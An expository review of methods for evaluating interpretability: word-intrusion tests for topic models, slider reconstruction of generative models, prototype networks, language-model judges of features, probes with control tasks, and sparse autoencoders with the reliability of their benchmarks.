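A topic model represents each document as a mixture of topics, each of which is a probability distribution over words. The mixture resembles a soft assignment to clusters. An article about the film business, for example, might be 60% cinema and 40% commerce. Researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words of new documents (held-out likelihood), and assumed that the topics made sense to readers. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption.

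In their word-intrusion task, a participant sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. The intruder is easy to spot if the other five words have a clear theme, such as farm animals. A random guess is right one time in six. Because the task has a correct answer, it guards against people seeing patterns in random lists, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did.

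The study compared three models that differ mainly in their assumptions about how topics are mixed in each document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) has no prior on the mixtures. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) has a prior under which the topics' shares are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) draws a vector from a Gaussian that allows correlations, then converts the vector into shares. Chang and colleagues fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid crowd workers did each task.

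The CTM had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five it gave the best average rank to the words that appeared. But workers were least reliable at finding intruders in its topics. Across the models, those with higher likelihood tended to get lower scores from readers. In one LDA topic, the most probable words included "committee", "legislation", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

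The CTM's result may be partly due to the test. Chang and colleagues point out that the CTM's topics are correlated, so an intruder from a related topic may fit in quite well. But the CTM also did worst on a second task, in which workers read the start of a document and had to pick which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. Across the models, better statistical fit therefore did not guarantee more readable topics.

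The second task also shows that a reader can understand every topic and still disagree with the model about which topics a document belongs to. Workers and an LDA model agreed well on the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is about a dance, but poorly on "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

### Reproducing an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave participants a slider for each latent dimension. The program decodes two latent vectors from held-out data into images. One image is the target, and the participant adjusts the other with the sliders to match it. A display shows how closely the two match. The participant succeeds at a 90% match (75% for handwritten digits) and may skip a target after 30 seconds of trying (45 for digits). A participant who knows which slider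 controls size, for example, can use it without experimenting first.

Ross and colleagues first used two data sets with known factors, dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve is a straight line plus a sine wave, with five factors such as slope and frequency. The researchers compared a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a "ground-truth" model with one slider per factor. All three models had five dimensions, and 15 crowd workers per data set tried each one.

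Ross and colleagues compared five models on handwritten digits, for which no complete list of factors exists, with 15 workers for each model. Besides the autoencoder and the VAE, they tested β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation more heavily, and InfoGAN, an image generator trained to make some of its inputs easy to recover from its images. The fifth model was a β-TCVAE that received digit labels during training, so workers could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with sliders.

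| Data | Model | Targets reproduced | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
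| Digits | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

On the synthetic data, the VAE scored between the autoencoder and the ground truth, as it did on disentanglement. On the digits, it did only slightly better than the autoencoder, and people rated it slightly harder to use. An ordinary Gaussian regulariser therefore helped people in two of the three cases.

β-TCVAE did better on the digits, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. A rough 95% interval for its lead over the autoencoder runs from 5 to 43 percentage points. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and set a correspondingly strict threshold. On completion rates, the ground truth's lead over the autoencoder passed it on both synthetic data sets, but the VAE's lead did not.

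Each target also came from the model under test. A model that draws only a narrow range of images might give participants easier targets, even if its sliders are no easier to understand. β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error on the digits, 25.4 compared with 16.2 for the VAE, so it probably had this advantage. Ross and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains their results. The ground-truth model for Sinelines can draw every curve exactly and still did best, and the model with digit labels beat β-TCVAE despite a lower reconstruction error. These comparisons don't show how much of β-TCVAE's lead over the VAE comes from easier targets.

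Ross and colleagues excluded workers who failed to reproduce any of the seven digit targets. In the ten-dimensional versions, this left 42% of workers for the autoencoder and 88% for the model with digit labels. The exclusions probably make the harder models look easier than they are, so the true gaps may be larger than reported.

### What participants thought the sliders did

In a separate study, ten students recruited through computer science mailing lists talked through the digit task as they did it. Each tried the autoencoder, β-TCVAE and the model with digit labels, and could write a label beside each slider. Five students used versions with five continuous dimensions, and the other five used versions with ten.

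In the five-dimensional models, no dimension of the autoencoder received more than one label from students. One dimension of the model with digit labels received five, including "Rotation", "LR Skew" and "ccw" (counter-clockwise), which all describe a tilt. The students' labels for β-TCVAE agreed less. They described one of its dimensions as "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", which suggests that it mixed stroke style with digit identity. When asked whether they understood many of the dimensions, students gave the model with digit labels an average of 3.6 out of 5 and the autoencoder 1.4. With ten dimensions, the score for the model with digit labels fell to 2.4.

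For several sliders of the ten-dimensional β-TCVAE, students wrote "nothing", "ignore" or "no". These sliders control unused dimensions, which are easy to recognise with a slider. The remaining dimensions can be useful even without a name. One student understood what some of the sliders did but could not think of an agreed word for it.

In a smaller pilot study, one participant was confused that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally, although Marconato and colleagues consider such rotated axes intuitive. This does not settle whether rotated axes are intuitive, because the movement was also non-linear and a single reaction is weak evidence.

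Participants could sometimes reproduce a target without understanding the sliders. With the autoencoder, several moved one slider at a time and watched the match percentage. One said this took less mental effort than trying to understand the dimensions. But over successive targets, participants improved most consistently with the ground-truth models and the model with digit labels, and sometimes got worse with the autoencoder. This supports Ross and colleagues' view that people were learning what the more readable dimensions meant.

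The labels still do not show that a dimension is a named feature. Ross and colleagues did not ask participants to use a dimension's label to predict its value for a new photograph or drawing. The students also saw only what the decoder did with each value, so they could have mislabelled dimensions in the same way as with the discs on the chequered cloth. The method requires a decoder, so it cannot be used with LeJEPA, and a screen with hundreds of sliders would be hard to use.

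### Why guessing one dimension at a time was less informative

For comparison, Ross and colleagues gave other crowd workers a more conventional test on the synthetic data. Each worker saw an image or curve and had to say whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. They could look at latent traversals or at groups of examples with low, medium and high values. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

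None of the measures separated the models reliably. With groups of examples from dSprites, workers were right 75% of the time for the ground truth and 61% for the autoencoder. With Sinelines, they did better on the autoencoder (81%) than on the ground truth (65%).

The think-aloud sessions suggest why. Participants matched pictures by eye without needing to work out what a dimension meant. The autoencoder's high and low examples of Sinelines sometimes varied so little that matching was trivial. Some ground-truth questions were nearly impossible because different values produced pictures that looked the same. A rotation close to 0 degrees looks the same as one close to 360, and a change in a wave's frequency is invisible when its amplitude is close to zero.

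The layout of the pictures mattered too. In traversals of dSprites, workers judged vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. The layout may therefore cause a reader to miss a simple factor.

### Prototypes that people can look at

A network without a decoder can still show people examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies images by their similarity to learned prototypes. Each prototype is a centroid for part of an image, such as the head of one species of bird.

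The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The loss favours correct classification, pulls some region of each image towards a prototype of the image's class, and pushes regions away from the prototypes of other classes. Next, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest region vector from the training images of its class, so a reader can look at the real patch it came from. Finally, training adjusts the weights of the last layer.

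For a region at distance *d* from a prototype, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the similarity score as

log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*)),

where *ε* is a small positive constant. With *ε* = 0.0001, the score is 9.2 for an exact match and 0.7 at a distance of 1. The classifier takes each prototype's highest score in the image and, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes, adds up the weighted scores for each class.

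*This looks like what?* (2025) explains that people consider this design interpretable because the last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. A reader can therefore follow the arithmetic exactly. But the explanation "this looks like that" also requires the network's measure of similarity to match human judgements of similarity, and the loss does not ensure this.

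Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether a network's similarity scores can differ from what people see as similar, using ProtoPNets with three different encoders trained on photographs of 200 bird species. They changed small areas of a photograph by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which people can hardly see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still classified all the altered images correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the faulty explanation.

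Deliberately crafted noise is unlikely in ordinary use, so their second experiment is more worrying. They trained new networks after applying strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species. A test photograph from one of these species matched its prototype well when compressed but much less well when uncompressed, although the two versions looked much alike to a person. Classification accuracy also fell. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but the displayed patch looked like an ordinary piece of a bird.

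These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur. The main results are selected examples, and the claims about what humans see as similar are based on images that look alike, not on ratings from participants. Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and accept that prototypes often give understandable explanations. They also found that adversarial training and data augmentation made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

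### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Imperfect prototypes might still be useful if they helped people notice when the classifier was wrong. *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation. Two of these, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. The others were Grad-CAM heatmaps and BagNet, which classifies images from small patches.

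Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations were not distinct enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses explanations to catch errors. A patch from a bird of the wrong species may look convincing because many species have similar heads and wings.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* is not a fair test of prototypes because participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. *HIVE* also showed the prototypes separately for each class and hid their activation values, whereas the classifiers compare an image with all the prototypes and use those values. Participants might have trusted a weak match less if they could have seen that it was weak.

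The criticism that the values were hidden is fair, since a real user could see them as part of the explanation. However, displaying them may not be enough, because the absurd matches in Hoffmann and colleagues' noise experiment had very high scores. Coarser questions would make the ratings more reliable, but they wouldn't make it easier to reject a convincing patch from the wrong class.

### A language model as the reader

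Human studies are slow, so some researchers ask a language model to judge features instead. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues did this in *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) to evaluate COH, a regulariser closely related to clustering.

COH requires that activations never be negative. For each latent dimension, or feature, it computes the variance of the inputs that activate it, weighting each input by its squared activation. Suppose the latent vectors lie on a line. If one feature is equally active on inputs at 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. If another is equally active on inputs at 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is only 0.01. Both features are active on two inputs, so a count of active inputs cannot distinguish them, but COH favours the second because its inputs are closer together.

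The same penalty applies to the features that are active on each input. Another term keeps every input close to the centres of its active features, and every feature close to the centres of its inputs. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that, under an additional condition on how distances change, the cloud of inputs and the cloud of features have similar large-scale shapes. For images of a 6 at different rotations, both clouds should form a circle, with each feature covering an arc of angles. Across five training runs, all the COH features were selective for angle, compared with 63% of features in an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty and 44% in a plain one.

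The regulariser does not determine which properties the features distinguish. With rotated 3s and 7s, some runs separated the digits, while others put them on a single circle and did not distinguish them. Gaukstad and colleagues count both outcomes as coherent.

Their test with a language model used small text networks with 256 features and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They listed the ten words that most activated each feature and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether all ten shared a category. Claude judged 81 of the 256 features interpretable in the first training run with COH, and none in a baseline network with non-negative embeddings but no COH. Over five runs, the averages were 87.6 and zero. COH had little effect on performance, as the networks predicted hidden words with 52.4% accuracy with it and 53.3% without it.

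A measure that did not involve a language model gave a similar result. Gaukstad and colleagues compared each feature's top 20 words with groups of neighbouring words in an ordinary network trained without either constraint. An average of 77.4 features had more than half their words match with COH, compared with 1.0 without it. The difference between the networks is probably real, although features score higher on both tests when their top words are close in meaning, which is roughly what COH is designed to produce.

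The exact count is less trustworthy. The judge rejected a baseline feature whose top words included eight places, such as "scotland" and "india", because "moving" and "located" also appeared. But it accepted "royal" and "domestic" in a group of nationalities and empires, and "8" in a group of two-digit numbers. Gaukstad and colleagues say that nearly all the COH features would count as interpretable under a looser standard, and that readers should treat the judge's numbers cautiously.

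Many accepted features also shared a label. The judge called eight of them "Years" and five "Past action verbs". These labels describe the lists well, but someone who knows only the label "Years" cannot predict which of the eight features is most active on "1993". The test also covered only the top ten words, so it doesn't show how a feature responds to the rest of the vocabulary.

A language model could reasonably replace the crowd workers in a word-intrusion test, and Chang and colleagues themselves suggested a computational substitute for human judgments. This would avoid a lot of human work. Two networks with 256 features each, trained five times, produce 2,560 word lists, which would require 20,480 judgments at eight workers per list. The model's judgments would be more convincing if it had to find a planted intruder, because researchers could then score its answers. They could also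 have it predict a feature's activation on unseen words from the label alone.

Even then, researchers would need people to rate a random sample of the same lists to check how closely the judge agrees with them. Gaukstad and colleagues used no human raters. Agreement could also depend on the readers, because a language model may recognise a gene family that only a biologist could name. A judge of word lists cannot replace the participants in Ross and colleagues' study or in *HIVE*, because those studies measured whether people could control an image or notice a wrong prediction.

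## Reading features in networks that are already trained

Developers train most large networks only to do a task well, without a codebook, a Gaussian penalty or any other constraint meant to make them readable. Adding such a constraint afterwards can reduce accuracy, as it did in Tamkin and colleagues' language models. Many researchers therefore leave the network unchanged and look for features in its activation vectors, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. A linear probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Without needing a chosen property, a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions and rewrites every activation vector in terms of them. People or language models then try to name these directions.

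### What a successful probe shows

A high probe score can reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network represents. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the network's vector for that word. If the vector merely identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb and score well even if the network represents no grammar.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for whether a probe is memorising words. The experimenter gives each distinct word a random tag and labels every occurrence of the word with it, so "walk" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this procedure for parts of speech. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe should be able to learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity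 is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, and one that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25. The second is better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy on the real task.

In Hewitt and Liang's tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Two layers of ELMo, an early language model, differed slightly in accuracy but substantially in selectivity. The second layer was about as accurate as a baseline of random representations but much more selective.

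Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in a control task, so the best possible control probe simply memorises each word's tag. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower when the probes read a randomly initialised network than when they read a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and a network that identifies words very clearly could get a low selectivity for that reason alone.

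Random labels can also test whether a probe relies on one particular correlated factor. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" states in language models' step-by-step reasoning. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual labels meaningless. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' scores, though a probe could still beat this control by detecting easy questions.

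Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information. An experimenter can test for use by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. But if a network stores size in two directions, removing one leaves size available in the other, and a newly fitted probe would find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore states in its full title that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. The paper's own probes easily passed the random-label check. They were almost perfectly accurate on two of three artificial tasks, while the control probes stayed at the baseline. These results left little doubt that the information was present, but they did not test whether the network used it.

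### Three features in two dimensions

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A researcher who doesn't know what a network represents could instead inspect its coordinates one at a time, but this fails if the network represents more features than it has coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this situation superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

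Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates but represents three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it concerns law and whether it concerns cooking. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

French (1, 0), law (−0.5, 0.87), cooking (−0.5, −0.87).

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. An English contract lies at (−0.5, 0.87) and a French one at (0.5, 0.87). A first coordinate of 0.5 could mean a French contract, a French recipe or a text that is half in French. Rotating the axes cannot remove this ambiguity, because two axes cannot represent three features separately.

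The vectors remain readable if few features occur together. When at most two are present and strengths are never negative, each point in the plane corresponds to only one combination, so (0.5, 0.87) can only represent a French contract. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel out and the vector is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

Superposition may also be a side effect of Gaussian constraints. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises this possibility in a footnote. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, but the sum of many of them looks increasingly Gaussian, so a VAE's prior might force a network to use superposition. This would make its individual dimensions harder to read.

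### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from the activation vectors alone. For an activation vector *a*, it computes

*z* = σ(*Wa* + *b*) and *â* = *Dz* + *c*.

The encoder's output *z* has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the columns of *D*, each multiplied by its number in *z*. In the example, *D* would hold the three directions and *z* would be (1, 1, 0) for a French contract. A common loss is

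‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|,

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparse codes.

Reconstruction alone would not determine the code, because the three directions add up to zero and raising all the strengths by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A French text could have the code (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1), but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The columns of *D* have a fixed length of one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making *z* small and *D* large.

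The penalty also shrinks the strengths. For a French text, the loss is (1 − *z*₁)² + λ*z*₁, which is lowest at *z*₁ = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Newer sparsity rules avoid this shrinkage. TopK, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Its loss penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, and that number can vary between inputs.

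Real dictionaries are far larger than this one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by its explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that it reproduces. In a stricter test, they replace the original activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the network predicts text. In He, Wang and colleagues' experiments, allowing more active features generally improved results on this test but had little effect on explained variance. Reconstructions with similar explained variance can therefore differ in how well they preserve the network's behaviour.

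### From a list of examples to a tested name

SAE features come without names. In the basic procedure Peng and colleagues describe, a language model is given texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is weak, and is asked what concept the first group shares. One feature is active on English, French and Spanish sentences about Byzantium, so "Byzantine Empire" is a natural name. But Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns in the top examples for random directions, so a plausible name still has to be tested.

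Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a description of an SAE feature can be used to predict which passages activate it. This is close to what a named feature requires. They took 200 random features from each SAE and had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each one from up to 15 strongly activating passages. A separate copy of the model received only the description and predicted which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. A fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

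The test is fairly easy to pass because random passages rarely resemble the activating ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of sentences, all of them about tax, and its description is "economics", which fits 5% of sentences. In a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, the description fits all the activating passages and about two of the inactive ones, so it scores about 98%. In ordinary text, only one in five of the sentences it fits would activate the feature. Including inactive passages on neighbouring subjects would show that the description is too broad.

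Researchers can also test a feature's name by changing the feature and observing the output. He, Wang and colleagues looked for features that were frequently and strongly active during a refusal, then used them to steer the Qwen3 language models towards refusing requests. They report that selected features can cause refusals. However, they count any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the example they used to find the features began with those words, so a feature for apologies could pass the same test.

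RAVEL is a benchmark for more selective edits, which copy feature values from one word to another. After values are copied from Tokyo to Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. A training procedure chooses which features to copy, so a good score is evidence for the chosen set as a whole but does not confirm the label of any single feature.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that names based on top examples are only correlational, because they do not describe what the feature changes. They instead use the network's weights, multiplying a feature's column of *D* by the matrix that produces the output scores to find which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", so naming it "trust" would misdescribe some of its effect.

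Liu and Deng classed a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. The exact share means little because Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. In a more informative test, they switched off 100 semantic features per layer on the prompts that activated them most and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that had failed the criteria.

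A feature can need one description for what activates it and another for its effect on the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers had many features that recognised particular tokens but almost none that promoted particular tokens. The late layers showed the reverse. Describing a late feature from the passages that activate it may therefore capture its inputs but miss its main effect.

### Different seeds, different features

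A correctly named feature may still be absent from another dictionary trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

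Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

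Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a prediction test. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Features found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one run were easy to describe. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

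The percentages depend on the set-up. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. SAEs with the older penalty on strengths overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty found over 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local optima. They conclude that an SAE's features usefully divide up the activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

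### Larger dictionaries and different units

The number of features also affects what each one represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain canonical features, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

Their example has three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, their sum has length 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ with two features and 1.41λ with one. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, even though it contains no new information. This feature resembles the centroid for large, bright discs, which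 also combined two factors.

Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add, using SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added each feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, which means the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Features that resembled existing ones tended to raise the error by counting the same information twice. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both a "blue" feature and a "square" feature.

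Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features of smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, since a larger dictionary is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features.

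Even the units of the activations affect which features an SAE finds. Scaling one direction up 100 times multiplies errors along it by 100 and their contribution to the squared loss by 10,000. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested this on synthetic factors with known directions. Removing such a scaling before training raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91. But when they generated the factors in the scaled coordinates, removing the scaling lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48. The activations held the same information with or without the scaling, so choosing the right units requires an assumption about how the features arose, much as the identifiability theorems require assumptions about the data.

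### Can random directions do as well?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that scores well has found real features. They first generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

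The true directions in Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so ordinary SAEs were compared with three deliberately handicapped versions. The first had random, fixed decoder directions, and the second had random, fixed encoder weights. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The third version did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on the naming test and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. On sparse probing, which predicts a property such as a text's language from a few chosen features, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. The paper's abstract reports these comparisons, but the word "random" overstates how restricted the directions were. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting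 point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated target, so training can still change the directions substantially.

The strictly fixed versions did clearly worse on some tests. Their explained variance was about 0.6, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE, and they scored about 0.6 on RAVEL. But in single-feature probing, fixed random decoder directions matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting, and fixed random encoder weights reached 0.65. Among tens of thousands of features, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. About 30% of the features with random encoder weights also scored above 0.7 on the naming test. Good results on naming or single-feature probing are therefore weak evidence that training found something, while reconstruction and editing tests do distinguish trained SAEs from strictly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the evaluation methods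 and do not reject SAEs as such.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

A score might still rank trained SAEs correctly even if random directions can nearly match it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, by repeating them with new random seeds and by tracking them through training. For three kinds of score, he also compared the results with the truth, using synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features.

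Targeted probe perturbation did badly. It removes the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes still work. When it removed 50 features, the same SAE averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. For a single comparison to be reliable, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the average score. At the usual setting of ten features, the score had essentially no correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

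Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features stops a probe from relying on a misleading association, such as one between being a doctor and being male. In the synthetic test, a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When 500 features were removed, the two scores fell as training went on, as if training made an SAE worse. Chanin recommends avoiding both scores.

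Sparse probing was the most dependable measure. A version with 113 data sets varied by only 0.2% between seeds, and scores on the synthetic version generally rose as the match to the true directions improved. But with 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score can therefore rank dictionaries sensibly and still be high for mediocre ones, which is consistent with how well the random versions did.

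Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design with three training seeds each, and on several scores the top-ranked variant was different for each seed. He could not check the naming test or RAVEL against ground truth, because synthetic features have no meaning in ordinary language. The naming test gave stable results when repeated, but it could still be measuring the wrong thing.

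### New combinations of familiar features

Probes and SAEs can both fail when known features occur together for the first time. In the example with three directions, suppose the training texts include French contracts and English food regulations, but no French recipes. A probe for French can use the weights (1, 0.58), which give 1 for French, 0 for law and −1 for cooking. French contracts score 1 and food regulations score −1, so a cutoff of 0.5 classifies both correctly. But a French recipe scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe fails to detect the French.

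The weights (1, 0) with a cutoff of 0 would classify the recipe correctly too, but both probes fit the training texts perfectly, so there is no way to tell from those texts which one will fail. No single set of weights can measure the strength of French in every pair, because the weights need to be (1, 0.58) when French occurs with law and (1, −0.58) when it occurs with cooking. A standard SAE encoder has the same problem, since it also applies one fixed set of weights per feature. A program that knows the three directions can instead search for the sparsest combination that produces each vector, and will correctly identify French and cooking.

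*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) explains why this matters more as the number of features grows. With a million possible features and 100 active at once, a search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical activation vector has 4,096. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, but they show that a network can represent a feature linearly even when no linear probe can read it reliably.

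The tests used synthetic data with up to 10,000 features, in combinations that were absent from training. When a search for each input's code used the true feature directions, a classifier trained on the resulting codes was right about 97% of the time at every problem size. When an older method that uses the same kind of search learned the directions, accuracy was 92% on problems with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. On larger problems this method learned poor directions and lost its advantage. SAE codes gave no consistent improvement over the raw activations, even with more training data.

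Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept the SAE's dictionary of directions but replaced its encoder with a search. This barely helped, so the main problem was that the directions were wrong, which a better encoder cannot fix.

The failure on new combinations has not been proven in real language models. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the search method, 95.6% for the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The three ranked in the same order in some of the synthetic tests, but the gaps here are small and no known combination was missing from the training texts.

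### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept much of the criticism and defend SAEs for a different purpose. They review a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built on the raw activations. In another comparison, with 500 concepts, simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting or further training was better at making a model write about them. All these tasks begin with an already chosen concept. The SAEs' disadvantage in detection is unsurprising, because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original vector.

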